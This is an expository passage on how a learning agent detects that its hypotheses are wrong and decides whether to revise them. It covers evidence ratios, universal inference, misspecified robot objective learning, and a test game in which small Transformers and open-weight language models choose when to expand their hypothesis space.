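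Statisticians widely agree that some such check is needed. Gelman, Meng and Stern argue that any meaningful Bayesian analysis should include one, and Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, agrees that the updated weights show only which options are less bad. They disagree about what the tail probability means. If the agent updates first, the test is lenient because it uses the same data the agent has just fitted its worlds to. Suppose its set had contained a world for every possible chance of B working, all equally weighted. After 12 failures in 12 presses, the updated set would give another 12 failures a probability of 52%. A check on the number of failures would never give a value below 5% for this set, so a 5% cut-off would never reject it.

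The epidemiologist Sander Greenland raised this problem of calibration in an exchange that Gelman (2014) published as *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks*. Gelman saw no problem, because the number is the probability that new data would be more extreme than the old, and he preferred to use graphs. The importance of calibration depends largely on whether the aim is to explore how a model misfits or to reject it at a known rate. An agent with no person to inspect its graphs needs to reject models at a known rate.

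The agent also needs a test that remains valid when repeated. A conventional 5% test for too few lights would reject the two worlds at the eighth press, where the probability of one light or none is 9/256, or 3.5%. That result is sound if the agent decided beforehand to press exactly eight times. But if it applies the test after every press and stops at the first rejection, the chance of rejecting a true world is about 6% within 12 presses and 10% within 20, and approaches certainty if the agent keeps pressing indefinitely.

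### The evidence ratio

The remaining test uses an explicit rival. A *catch-all predictor* is a flexible forecaster that learns from the results as they come in and is not tied to any particular world. The *evidence ratio* is the probability this forecaster gave the data, divided by the probability given by the best-fitting world in the set:

$$E_n = \frac{\prod_{s=1}^{n} q(o_s \mid o_1, \dots, o_{s-1})}{\max_w \prod_{s=1}^{n} p_w(o_s)}$$

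Here *q* is the catch-all's forecast for each observation, based on the earlier ones, and *p_w* is the observation's probability under world *w*. The agent rejects the whole set when the ratio reaches 1/α, where α is the false alarm rate it will accept. For a rate of 5%, the threshold is 20.

*When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the logarithm of this ratio, with a catch-all that keeps a smoothed count of past results for each input. The paper contrasts this measure with surprise, which rises after any improbable result, even when the set is adequate. The ratio grows when the best world's errors have a pattern that the catch-all can learn.

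For button B, a suitable smoothed count is Laplace's rule:

$$\text{chance of a light on the next press} = \frac{\text{lights so far} + 1}{\text{presses so far} + 2}$$

An agent that initially considered every chance of a light between 0 and 1 equally probable would make the same forecasts as the rule. The rule gives a light a probability of 1/2 at first and 1/4 after two failures, so the light on the third press halves the ratio. Each later failure raises it. With one light in *n* presses, the rule gives the whole series a probability of 1/[*n*(*n* + 1)], and the ratio is 2ⁿ/[*n*(*n* + 1)].

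| Presses of B, with one light | Probability of one light or none in either world | Evidence ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.67 |
| 8 | 3.5% | 3.6 |
| 10 | 1.1% | 9.3 |
| 11 | 0.6% | 15.5 |
| 12 | 0.3% | 26.3 |

The ratio passes 20 on the twelfth press, and the agent rejects both worlds. A forecaster given the true chance of 0.1 from the start would gain an average of 0.53 bits per press over the two worlds, so the ratio would reach 20 in about eight presses. Laplace's rule takes longer because it has to estimate the chance from the presses.

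If B had lit the lamp six times in 12, the ratio would have been 0.34. The two worlds would have given the results about three times as much probability as the catch-all, because the catch-all gives some probability to many chances far from one half. Both runs have the same total surprise, 12 bits, but the ratio clearly distinguishes them.

The catch-all resembles a "none of the above" option, which could instead be added to the set with a small weight. Gelman and Shalizi warn that such an addition would generally change the conclusions a lot, even if someone could calculate its predictions. After the 12 presses, Laplace's rule would have a weight of 21% if it started at 1%, and 74% if it started at 10%. The evidence ratio doesn't require choosing a starting weight.

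### Why repeated checks do not raise the false alarm rate

Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan (2019) prove in *Universal Inference* that the threshold of 1/α works for almost any set of models, even if the agent checks the ratio after every observation. Applied to the box, their argument starts by supposing that world 1 is true, so that any alarm is false.

1. Let *L* be the catch-all's probability for the data divided by world 1's probability. Before the first press, *L* is 1.
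2. After two failures, Laplace's rule gives a light a probability of 1/4 and a failure 3/4, while world 1 gives each 1/2. A light would therefore multiply *L* by 1/2, and a failure would multiply it by 3/2. If world 1 is true, these are equally probable, so the average multiplier is 1. This holds for every press. To find the average, one multiplies each *q/p* by *p* and adds up the results. The *p* cancels, which leaves the sum of the catch-all's probabilities, and that is 1.
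3. *L* therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets. Suppose the gambler will stop on reaching $20. If the chance of getting there were above 1 in 20, the gambler would have more than $1 on average, which fair bets cannot achieve. The chance of ever reaching $20 is thus at most 5%, however long the gambler plays. This is Ville's inequality, from 1939.
4. The agent does not know which world is true, so it divides by the probability under the best-fitting one. That is at least as large as the probability under world 1, so the evidence ratio is never larger than *L* and can reach 20 only if *L* does.

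Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, build a general theory of evidence on this comparison with betting. The agent may stop for any reason or carry on after a disappointing result, and it may choose which button to press next based on earlier results. If it rejects a set and builds another, it starts a new ratio, and the total risk has to cover all the sets it will ever test. Ma and colleagues give the *j*th set a rate of α/[*j*(*j* + 1)]. These rates add up to α. If α is 5%, the thresholds are 40 for the first set and 120 for the second.

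The catch-all must make each forecast before the observation arrives. If the agent waited until after the 12 presses and then chose the best-fitting chance, 1/12, as its rival, the ratio would be 131 instead of 26. A rival constructed afterward to match the exact series would score 4,096 whatever the results were, which is the lottery mistake again. For data that are already complete, Wasserman and colleagues' basic version prevents this by using one half to fit the rival and the other to calculate the ratio.

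The guarantee makes the test less sensitive. If one of the worlds is true, the chance that the ratio reaches 20 within the first 12 presses is about 1.2%, well below the permitted 5%. *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) reports that *Universal Inference*'s tests are typically less efficient than the standard likelihood ratio test, by a factor of about 2 to 4, where the standard test is valid.

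An agent that tests only once can recover some of the loss. Under the rule in *Universal inference for variance components* (2025), the agent draws a random number *U* between 0 and 1 and rejects if the ratio is above *U*/α. With a ratio of 15.5 and α set to 5%, it would reject with a probability of 78%, so the verdict depends partly on the random draw.

An agent with a very large set of worlds may be unable to find the one that fits best. Wasserman and colleagues show that it can instead use an upper bound on the probability that world gives the observations. The bound makes the ratio smaller, so the test misses more failures but raises no extra false alarms.

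### One world must fit all the data

The denominator of the ratio is the probability of all the data under a single world. Suppose the agent presses A ten times in the morning and gets eight lights, then ten times in the evening and gets two. World 1, in which A works 80% of the time, fits the morning well, and world 2, in which it works 20% of the time, fits the evening. If the agent could choose the best world for each session separately, the ratio against Laplace's rule would be 0.006 and nothing would seem wrong.

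But A's chance does not change during the day in either world, so world 1 has to account for the evening too, and world 2 for the morning. Under either world, the probability of the 20 results is 1/4,096 of what it is when each world is used only for the session it suits. The correct ratio is 23.4, so the agent rejects the set. Laplace's rule does not allow for a change during the day either, but it predicts the mixture of results better than either world.

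Joint fitting matters just as much when the agent chooses what to test. When Ma and colleagues let their program refit its model to each possible experiment separately, the share of hidden mechanisms it identified exactly fell from 89.5% to 70.5%.

### What the rival can detect

Laplace's rule counts lights and ignores their order. If the lamp strictly alternates, the ratio after 12 presses is 0.34, the same as for any other series with six lights, so the agent has no reason to doubt its worlds. A second catch-all could apply Laplace's rule to whether the lamp changes from one press to the next. Its ratio is 171 for the alternating lamp but only 3.1 for the original series, which has one light, on the third press.

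The agent can hedge by averaging the probabilities that the two catch-alls give to the data. The average is also a proper forecast, so the guarantee still holds. The combined ratio is 85.5 for the alternating lamp. For the original series it is 14.7, which is below the threshold, but one more failed press would raise it to 24.9. Covering a second kind of failure therefore delays detection of the first by one press here. The test still can't detect a failure that none of the rivals can learn to predict, so a low ratio means only that these particular rivals did not predict the data much better than the set did.

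With enough data, however, comparison with a good rival will reveal even trivial errors. If B worked 49% of the time, the ratio with Laplace's rule would typically pass 20 after about 40,000 presses, even though the two worlds would be adequate for most purposes. Gelman and Shalizi take it for granted that their own models are false and use checks to find out how they fail. After a rejection, the agent still has to judge whether the error is large enough to matter.

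### Sets that are too flexible to fail

Some sets are so flexible that no result can count against them. If the agent had a separate world for each of the 4,096 possible series, one of them would have predicted the actual results with certainty. The ratio's denominator would then be 1, so no rival could give the results a higher probability.

Müller, Luo and Barber (2025) prove in *Are all models wrong?* that a similar limit applies to every test. They consider a class of models that predict an outcome from an input, and ask whether *n* observations can show that every model in the class makes some errors. They assume only that the observations are independent draws from the same process. Whatever that process is, the test must have a probability of at most α of rejecting a class that contains a perfect model. How well a test can do under this constraint depends on how many observations the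 class can fit perfectly.

If no model in the class fits all *n* observations perfectly, the agent can conclude that every model in it is wrong. It can also put a lower limit on how wrong they are. The lowest average error that any model achieves on the sample tends to be too optimistic, because the agent picks that model for its fit to the sample. Müller and colleagues show that, with a probability of at least 1 − α, α times this error is a lower limit on the error that any model in the class can achieve in general.

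Suppose instead that the class can fit *N* observations perfectly, where *N* is much larger than *n*². However wrong the class is, the chance that a valid test rejects it is then at most

$$\alpha + \frac{n^2}{2N}$$

With 100 observations, a class that can fit a million, and α at 5%, this is 5.5%. The agent would do almost as well by ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time. The reason is similar to the birthday problem, which asks how likely two people in a group are to share a birthday. Suppose a process draws its results from a fixed list of a million cases. The class contains a perfect model of that list, so a valid test must rarely reject the class. But 100 draws would almost certainly contain no repeats, so the agent could not tell this process from one that produces a new case every time.

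When *N* lies between *n* and *n*², the answer depends on the class. For example, a class might contain only functions that take a limited number of different values, as regression trees do. Suppose the limit is 1,500 values and the agent has 100 observations. If one of these functions were exactly right, some of the 100 outcomes would almost certainly be equal. If all 100 are different, the agent can reject the class, even though it contains a function that fits every outcome. For linear functions with many more variables than observations, however, Müller and colleagues find that no valid test is informative for a broad range of processes.

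The agent's two worlds are far from this limit because the chances in each are fixed. The limit matters for agents that use very flexible models, such as large neural networks. If a fitted model predicts badly, the agent must decide whether to look for a better one in the same class or move to a richer class. It can measure the fitted model's error on held-out data. But to show that no other model in the class would do better, it may need far more observations, or an assumption about the process that it cannot test.

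## Finding the cause of the failure and deciding whether to investigate

The agent has pressed button B 12 times, seen one light and rejected both of its worlds, but it still doesn't know why it saw so few lights. The cause could be bad luck, a weak button, a worn contact, a poor camera or a mechanism the agent has never thought of, and each requires a different response. A few simple checks can rule out some of these causes before the agent takes on the harder task of searching for new worlds.

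### Five causes and the checks that separate them

| Cause | What it would mean for button B | Cheap check |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | B works half the time and the agent was unlucky | Repeat the test and see whether the failures continue |
| Local exception | B is weak and everything else is as expected | Vary the input and see whether only B fails |
| Change over time | B worked half the time until a contact wore out | Wait, test again and compare old results with new ones |
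| Faulty sensor | The lamp lights, but the agent's camera misses it | Use a second instrument |
| Missing world | Something the agent has not considered controls the lamp | Vary the input and see whether the failures follow a pattern |

Pressing B again helps test whether the failure was noise. Five more presses will all fail only 3% of the time if B works half the time, but 59% of the time if it works 10% of the time. Repetition alone can't tell the other causes apart, because any of them could make the failures continue.

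Waiting can reveal a change. If the lamp has overheated, B may work better after the lamp has been off for an hour, whereas a button that was always weak will not. Old records can also reveal a change. If B lit the lamp on 10 of 20 presses last week and on 1 of 12 today, something has probably changed.

A faulty sensor can produce the same observations as a weak button. If B works half the time and the camera misses four lights in five, the agent will see a light on 10% of presses, and pressing B again won't reveal whether the button or the camera is at fault. The agent could feel whether the bulb is warm. It could also press A, since with a camera this bad it would see a light on only 16% of those presses instead of 80%. A second instrument helps only if it doesn't share the fault, because two cameras behind the same dirty window will give the same wrong reading.

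An agent can vary its input to tell whether a failure is a local exception or a sign that the true world is missing from those it considers. For instance, B might work only right after someone has pressed A. An agent that pressed B 12 times in a row would probably not discover this, but alternating the buttons would reveal it. If B does equally badly whatever the agent does beforehand, the agent may only need to note that B is weak.

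### How adjustable noise hides a failure

Many models include a noise level that the agent can fit to its data. This is convenient, but it can make a real failure disappear. Suppose each world allows for some share *s* of presses on which the lamp behaves like a fair coin. In world 1, the chance that A lights the lamp becomes

$$0.8\,(1 - s) + 0.5\,s$$

In an earlier example, button A lit the lamp eight times in ten in the morning and twice in ten in the evening. The evidence ratio was 23.4, enough to reject both worlds. If the noise is adjustable, the best fit is *s* = 1, which gives every result a probability of one half. The ratio then falls to 0.27, and the test no longer detects a problem. The agent has mistaken a change in the button for noise. It now forecasts a 50% chance of a light in both sessions, when forecasts of 80% for the morning and 20% for the evening would have been much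 better.

At this noise level, no single result has a surprise above 1 bit, so none can look like a failure, though a long run may still reveal the problem. This kind of noise doesn't improve the predictions for button B, because both worlds already gave B a chance of one half and Laplace's rule learned to do better. But if the agent could also adjust whether the noise more often turns the lamp on or off, it could choose noise that mostly turns the lamp off and explain away B's failures too. One precaution is to measure the noise separately, in conditions the agent understands well, and then hold it fixed.

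### Robots that infer how well they understand a person

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) uses this effect as a warning sign. It studies a robot arm that learns what a person wants from the person's pushes. The robot has a list of features that the person might care about, such as a cup's distance from the table. If the person cares about something else, such as the robot's distance from their body, a conventional learner still treats the push as evidence about the listed features. It may infer that the person wants the cup nearer the table, because the push happened to move it that way.

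Their robot infers the noise level along with the person's objective. The model is

$$P(u \mid \theta, \beta) = \frac{e^{-\beta\, C_\theta(u)}}{\int e^{-\beta\, C_\theta(u')}\,du'}$$

Here *u* is the push, θ is a possible objective, written as a set of weights on the features, and *C*_θ(*u*) is the cost of the push under that objective, including the person's effort. β measures how closely the person's pushes follow the objective. If there were only two possible pushes and their costs differed by 1 unit, the person would choose the lower-cost push 95% of the time with β = 3 and half the time with β = 0.

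When β is zero, every push is equally probable under every objective, so a push doesn't change the robot's beliefs about which objective is correct. If the most probable β is close to zero for every objective on the list, the robot has reason to think that none of them explains the push.

Working out β and θ together takes too long while the arm is moving, so the robot estimates β first. It calculates the smallest push, *u**, that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push:

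$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\left(\lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert u^* \rVert^2\right)}$$

where *k* is the number of dimensions in which the person can push. As a simplified case, take *k* = 2 and suppose that only the downward part of a push changes the distance to the table. The estimate is then 1 divided by the square of the sideways part. A push that goes 1 unit down and 0.2 sideways gives 25. A push that goes 1 unit down and 3 sideways gives 0.11, which suggests that the person was not trying to bring the cup closer to the table.

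The robot then changes its weights by

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \alpha\, r\, \left(\Phi_{\text{pushed}} - \Phi_{\text{planned}}\right)$$

The bracketed term is how the push changed the features, α is the learning rate, and *r* is the robot's probability that some objective on its list explains the push. A conventional learner always sets *r* to 1. If *r* is 0.05, the robot makes a twentieth of the change a conventional learner would make.

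To test whether the estimate works, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to push a seven-jointed arm once while it carried a cup, to correct the cup's angle, its distance from the table or its distance from themselves. The researchers then calculated what β would have been if the robot's model had included different subsets of these features. The estimates were significantly higher when the model included the feature the person was correcting (p = 0.0017), and were close to zero when it didn't. Pushes meant to correct a missing feature still changed the included ones appreciably, so a conventional learner would have learned something false from them.

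A user study, also with 12 participants, compared the two learning rules on four tasks. In two tasks the robot carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot's list included the relevant feature in only one task of each pair. The researchers measured how far the features of the robot's path were from those of the desired path.

The robot that inferred β did significantly better when the relevant feature was missing (p = 0.001), with no significant difference when it was present (p = 0.9991). In a survey, participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046), but their ratings of whether the robot completed the task and understood what they wanted did not differ significantly. This is good evidence that the method prevents some false learning, although 12 people are too few to rule out a small disadvantage when the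 robot's list includes the relevant feature.

The robot's false lessons became smaller, but it did not discover what the person wanted. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to full demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through the whole task. In the paper's examples, the robot's features are efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. A perfect simulated demonstration of keeping the cup near the table gives the right objective the highest available β, and a real person's less exact demonstration gives it a somewhat lower β. But when a perfect demonstration keeps the cup away from a person's body, and distance from the body is not one of the robot's features, the robot's belief spreads almost evenly over all its objectives at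 the lowest values of β.

The 2020 paper also discusses what the robot should do when β is low. A robot working jointly with a person could stop and ask for clarification, while one carrying out a task beside someone who occasionally corrects it could ignore the push and carry on. If the person keeps repeating the push, asking seems better, since ignoring it protects the robot's old beliefs without giving the person what they want.

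A low β doesn't identify the cause either, because a clumsy person and a person with an unlisted objective can both make pushes that look inefficient. Repeated pushes may help, since a clumsy person's errors are likely to vary, while a person with an unlisted objective is likely to keep pushing the same way. The robot may also miss the failure altogether. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with a rich list may find, for each push, some objective that fits fairly well, and mistake a missing objective for slight noise. It would need much more input to show that no single objective fits all the pushes, just as neither of the agent's worlds could fit both the morning and evening presses of A.

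### A test environment with four causes of failure

An agent that knows the cause must still decide whether to act on it. Li and colleagues study this decision in the *Structural Revision Environment*, a small game in which they can calculate the probability of each explanation exactly. The game has 16 numbered positions, each labeled 0 or 1. At each step the learner predicts the label at one position and then sees a label, which has an 8% chance of being wrong.

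The learner starts with a simple family of rules, in which labels are 0 below some boundary and 1 at or above it. A richer family also includes intervals, in which labels return to 0 above an upper limit. Until the learner sees a position above that limit, an interval looks the same as a simple boundary. Each game belongs to one of four classes, and the learner isn't told which.

| Class | Share of games | What produces the labels |
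|---|---|---|
| Noise | 40% | A fixed boundary, with only the random errors |
| Exception | 20% | A fixed boundary, but one or two positions have the opposite label |
| Drift | 15% | A boundary that moves once during the game |
| Rule | 25% | An interval |

All four classes have the same random errors. The environment has no separate class for a faulty sensor, whose errors would follow a pattern.

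After a failure, the learner can *stay* with its current predictor, which already allows for the boundary moving once, *patch* one position by keeping a separate record of the labels there, or *expand* to a predictor that considers all four classes. In one version of the game, it can also *wait* to see the next label before choosing, for a penalty of 0.1 nats. Its score, also in nats, is the sum of the natural logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the labels that appeared, minus the penalties for its actions.

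There are 7,352 possible combinations of boundaries, exceptions, moves and intervals. Li and colleagues' reference policy updates the probability of each combination by Bayes' rule. For a single decision, it calculates each action's expected score over the rest of the game and picks the best action. Where the learner can act at every step, the policy looks two steps ahead and estimates the value of later steps by simulation. In 12-step games, which are short enough to solve completely, a version that calculated the value of later steps exactly came within 0.015 nats of the best possible score.

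### Why evidence alone does not settle the decision

Expansion has a single price, but its benefit builds up over later predictions. Let *p* be the probability that the learner needs the richer family and *H* the number of steps left. Let Δ be the loss per step from staying when the richer family is needed, and δ the loss per step from expanding when it isn't. If *c_E* is the price of expanding, then expanding now is better than never expanding when

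$$p > \frac{c_E/H + \delta}{\Delta + \delta}$$

Suppose expanding adds a fixed loss of 4 nats, Δ is 0.2 and δ is 0.05. With 80 steps left, the learner should expand if it is more than 40% sure that it needs the richer family. With 40 steps left, the threshold rises to 60%. With 20 left, expanding brings no net gain even if the learner is certain.

Patching is often a cheaper alternative. A patch and an interval can account for the same observed failures, so the benefit of expanding over patching comes from positions that the interval predicts and no patch covers. If there are *n* of these, and each costs the patched predictor an average of *g* nats per step, expansion beats patching when

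$$n\,g\,H > c_E - c_p$$

where *c_p* is the price of a patch. This assumes that the evidence has already established the rule and that neither predictor improves further. Suppose *g* is 0.1, expansion costs 4 nats and a patch costs 0.5. With 30 steps left, expansion pays if the rule covers at least two further positions. With 10 steps left, it has to cover at least four. Li and colleagues compared this approximation with the solved decisions in this environment and two others, and the typical error was small. The median ratio of the solved boundary to the predicted one was 0.98.

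Likewise, if the box's button B is weak for reasons that affect nothing else, a separate record of B's results covers every press that a new world would help predict. Then *n* is zero, and searching for a new world isn't worth more effort than keeping the record takes. If the box had ten more buttons that might share B's fault, the search could be worth much more.

This is why the number of failures can be a poor guide. In one comparison, Li and colleagues placed two failures at the ends of a region and left any positions between them untested. With 20 steps left and a patch price of 0.5, the highest expansion price worth accepting rises from about 3 nats for a region of two positions to about 14 for a region of five. The learner has seen two failing positions in both cases, but the larger region contains more positions where the rule would help.

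The size of a failure can also mislead. In another environment, where labels can be wrong by different amounts, Li and colleagues compared three patterns with the same total error. A single large error that did not recur was the most surprising observation, but the best response was to leave it alone, whatever the prices. The best response to an error that recurred at one input was a patch, and the best response to errors at inputs with a common property was expansion.

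These results support doing the low-effort checks in order, first repeating the test to see whether the failure recurs, then testing other inputs to see how far the problem extends. Further repeats add little. In the main environment, a third observation of the same failure hardly changed when expansion became worthwhile.

### One history, several best actions

Suppose a learner has 16 observations, and a boundary at position 4 fits all of them except two at position 15, which are both 0 where the boundary predicts 1. The probability that the 1s form an interval ending at position 14 is 71%, and the probability that position 15 is only an exception is 21%. The learner has never seen position 16, which should be 0 if the 1s form an interval and 1 if position 15 is an exception.

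The game announces the next position in advance, so the learner knows what it would find out by waiting. With 30 steps left, an expansion price of 4 and a patch price of 0.5, these are the expected scores when the next position is 16:

| Action | Expected score in nats |
|---|---|
| Stay | −15.62 |
| Expand | −13.32 |
| Patch | −12.86 |
| Wait | −12.53 |

Waiting is best, by 0.33 nats, because the next label will help the learner choose between patching and expanding. If the next position is 2 instead, both explanations predict the same label, so waiting has no benefit and the best action is to expand immediately.

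The best action also depends on the penalty for expanding and the number of steps remaining. When position 16 is next, raising the penalty from 0.5 to 16 changes the best action from expanding to waiting and then to patching. Raising the number of remaining steps from 5 to 40 changes the best action from patching to waiting. The past observations are the same in all these cases, so a rule based only on them would choose the same action every time.

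Some explanations remain impossible to separate. If an interval ends at position 15, it differs from a simple boundary only at position 16, and a boundary with an exception at 16 would produce exactly the same labels. The reference policy patches in most of these games and expands in 22% of them. If the same action is best under both explanations, the learner can take it without finding out which one is right.

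### How automatic triggers and small networks performed

Li and colleagues compared several ways of deciding when to expand. With a trigger, the agent expands automatically once some measure passes a threshold. The table shows each method's average loss relative to the reference policy, over 120 combinations of prices and game lengths.

| Method | Average loss per game, in nats |
|---|---|
| Surprise trigger with a fixed threshold | 2.31 |
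| Never patch or expand | 1.29 |
| Evidence-ratio trigger with a fixed threshold | 1.19 |
| Evidence-ratio trigger, retuned for each combination | 0.42 |
| Policy that counts failures and takes account of price and time | 0.24 |
| Small Transformers | 0.04 to 0.09 |

The fixed surprise trigger did worse than never responding to failures. The evidence ratio was a much better measure, but with a fixed threshold it barely beat never responding, because the threshold didn't depend on the resources required or the time remaining. The valid false alarm rate described earlier is still useful for deciding whether the set has failed, but it doesn't determine whether the set is worth fixing.

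Li and colleagues trained the small Transformers, neural networks of the type used in language models, from scratch on this game. Some learned by imitating the reference policy and others only from their scores. Both kinds gave price and remaining time nearly the same importance as the reference did. But at prices outside the range they had seen in training, they responded to price only about half as strongly as they should have. The networks trained only on scores also patched too rarely. In games with an exception, they patched without expanding 9% of the time, compared with 41% for the reference. All the networks learned only part of the value of waiting.

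### What the language models did

Li and colleagues also tested open-weight language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the OLMo 3, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3 and Qwen 3 families. They gave 13 of these models a description of the game, the prices and the past observations, and asked them to choose an action without reasoning first. The models were about as likely to expand when the labels came from an interval as when they came from a simple boundary.

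However, the failures had affected the models' predictions. At more than half of the points where the reference would expand, each model's label predictions had shifted towards those of the interval rule. Ten of the 13 models almost never chose to expand at those points, and the other three expanded often whether or not their predictions had shifted. The predictions also changed at positions where an interval and a simple boundary give the same label. This suggests that the models were reacting to the failures without having inferred the rule behind them.

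Adding a summary of the failures to the prompt made little difference. When the prompt instead stated how much the learner could expect to gain per step by expanding, all 13 models became more likely to expand as the gain rose, but the choices of 11 of them depended little on what the learner would give up to expand or how many steps were left.

Reasoning helped with this part of the problem. Li and colleagues let three models, Qwen 3 8B and two versions of OLMo 3 Think, reason at length before answering. When told the expected gain, all three weighed it against price and time in roughly the right proportions. When they had to work out the gain from the observations, only Qwen 3 8B usually finished its reasoning, and it estimated the gain poorly. Among its finished answers, it chose to expand in 18 of 228 cases with an interval (8%), whereas the reference expanded in 53%.

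Six larger models, with 32 billion parameters, were not clearly better at judging from the observations alone, but Li and colleagues did not let these six reason first. All these models are far smaller than the leading commercial systems, so the results do not show how well those systems would do.

### An agent that knows its list may be incomplete

In Li and colleagues' game, the learner knows what it must give up to expand and how long the game will last, and the richer family already exists. An agent outside such a game has to estimate what it would give up and how much time it has. It also has to judge the benefit of finding a world that it can't yet describe.

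Halpern and colleagues propose a way to include this benefit in a decision. Unlike the governor in their cobra story, who was certain of his model, the agent here suspects that her list of models is incomplete, without knowing what is missing. She gives each action *a* a chance ξ(*a*) of producing something that none of her models can explain, and she gives the discovery a value *v**. The value of the action is then

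$$\xi(a)\,v^* + (1 - \xi(a)) \times V(a)$$

where *V*(*a*) is the value she expects if no such surprise occurs, including the value of her later choices. If ξ is zero for every action, she behaves like the governor. Otherwise, she may try something that looks inferior under all her models because it could reveal that they are wrong.

For example, suppose the agent with the box is confident that A works 80% of the time, wants as many lights as possible and has 20 presses left. Pressing A each time should give 16 lights. It has never pressed both buttons together, and it expects this to light the lamp half the time. Trying it once and then returning to A should give 15.7 lights, so the experiment should mean 0.3 fewer lights if nothing unexpected happens.

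No discovery can produce more than 20 lights in 20 presses. Even if the agent sets *v** at this maximum, the experiment is worthwhile only if the chance of a surprise is above 7%:

$$20\,\xi + 15.7\,(1 - \xi) > 16$$

With 200 presses left, the same calculation gives a minimum chance of only 0.7%, because the agent would give up the same amount to run the experiment but have longer to use what it learned. As in Li and colleagues' game, the time left can change the decision without any new evidence.

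The two numbers are hard to justify. Halpern and colleagues include a rule for revising the chance of a surprise after each observation, but they don't say what the rule should be or where the first estimate should come from. The agent could base that estimate on its record. If two of its last 50 experiments with unfamiliar actions produced a result it couldn't explain, about 5% might be a reasonable starting point. This works only if the next experiment resembles the earlier ones, and an agent that doesn't know what it is missing has little basis for judging whether it does.

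In another of their examples, a tribe performs a ritual before every dawn, believing that the sun will not rise without it. The sun always rises, so the tribe's model has never failed. Skipping the ritual once would refute the model, but because the tribe has no record of surprises, it is likely to underestimate the chance that skipping would reveal a mistake.

The value of a discovery is even harder to estimate. In the box example it has an obvious upper limit, but in most situations it does not, and a rare discovery of enormous value could dominate the average. Surprises can also do harm, as the governor's did. Halpern and colleagues use one value for all unforeseen discoveries, whichever action produces them. An agent that did this would ignore that an experiment on a city could do more harm than a test of the lamp, which it could foresee without knowing what either would reveal.

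## Adding worlds that could explain the observation

An agent that decides to investigate a failure needs at least one new world that would have predicted the observation better. In the box example, suppose the agent thinks of two. In world 3, button B always has a 0.1 chance of lighting the lamp. In world 4, B needs time to recover, so it has a 0.5 chance after a minute's rest and a 0.1 chance if the agent presses it sooner. In both worlds, button A has the same chance of lighting the lamp as in world 1.

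| | Chance for A | Chance for B after a minute's rest | Chance for B if pressed sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| World 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| World 3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| World 4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The agent made its 12 presses of B in quick succession after a rest, and the light came on only on the third press. This sequence has a probability of 3.1% in world 3 and 1.7% in world 4, but 0.02% in worlds 1 and 2.

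World 3 differs from world 1 only in B's chance. World 4 also needs a variable that the agent has never tracked, the time since the last press of B. Methods for producing new worlds differ mainly in whether they can add such a variable.

### Spare states and new mappings

One method is to include spare hidden states in the agent's model from the start. Hidden states are possible causes of what the agent observes, and the model has a probability for each observation under each state. At first, a spare state provides no useful predictions. *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) describes this method for active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent forms beliefs and chooses actions by minimising quantities related to surprise.

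Suppose the agent can make ten kinds of observation and has seen only birds. Its bird state assigns a probability of 0.1% to seeing a cat, while a spare state assigns 10% to each of the ten observations. When a cat appears, it is 100 times more probable under the spare state, so the agent attributes the cat to that state and adds one to the state's count of cats. If every count starts at 1, the spare state's probability for a cat rises from 1/10 to 2/11 after one cat and to 11/20 after ten. The agent has learned a new concept by ordinary updating, without a separate step to create one.

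An agent that uses spare states to learn new concepts can learn only as many as it has spare states, although Da Costa and colleagues suggest that it could adjust that number by comparing models. It also has to describe each concept using observations it could already make. Unlike the reserve worlds in a plausibility ranking, which are complete from the start, a spare state is blank until the agent needs it.

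In *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience*, Van de Maele, Verbelen and colleagues (2026) instead add a component when the existing ones predict badly. Their simulated agent explores a maze with nine wells and earns rewards by visiting four goal wells in a fixed cycle (A, B, C, D, then A again). The locations of the goals change between blocks of trials. The agent stores the cycle, which they call a schema, separately from its mappings, each of which gives the goal locations in one layout. It adds a new mapping when the expected log likelihood of its observations under the current one falls below −5, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.7%.

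In a test with 40 blocks drawn from 20 layouts, the agent usually created one mapping per layout and reused it when the layout came up again. It learned faster than an agent that relearned a single mapping in every block, though both eventually performed equally well. When all 40 layouts were different, storing the old mappings had little effect. At the start of each block, the simulation reset the agent's belief about which mapping applied, which gave it some help in noticing changes.

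The threshold lets this agent add mappings but not schemas, so it could not learn a cycle with a fifth goal. In a harder version of the task, the second and fourth goals were in the same place, and the agent had to remember which goal it had just come from. It did well only when its designers gave it two states for the shared location. In the box example, a similar agent could add world 3 by storing a new chance for B, but it could not add world 4 unless it already tracked rest.

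### Unknown events and menus of edits

At the AAAI conference in 2014, Matthew Molineaux and David Aha presented FoolMeTwice, a planning agent that infers events for which it has no model. When an observation contradicts its expectations, the agent first tries to explain the discrepancy with events it knows about. If that fails, it supposes that an unknown event occurred and looks for conditions that could have triggered it. In simulations, learning about these events led to significantly more efficient plans. An agent like this could learn that B fails when pressed too soon, but only if it could include the time since the last press in its description of a trigger.

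Another approach gives the agent a fixed set of changes it can make to its model. In Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2023), *Supervised structure learning*, the model consists of factors, which are kinds of cause, such as an object's position. Each factor has several states, such as left and right, and one or more paths, which are ways of moving between states. As new data arrive, the agent compares its current model with versions that add a state or a path to an existing factor, or add a new factor. It keeps the best version and repeats this until the model stops growing.

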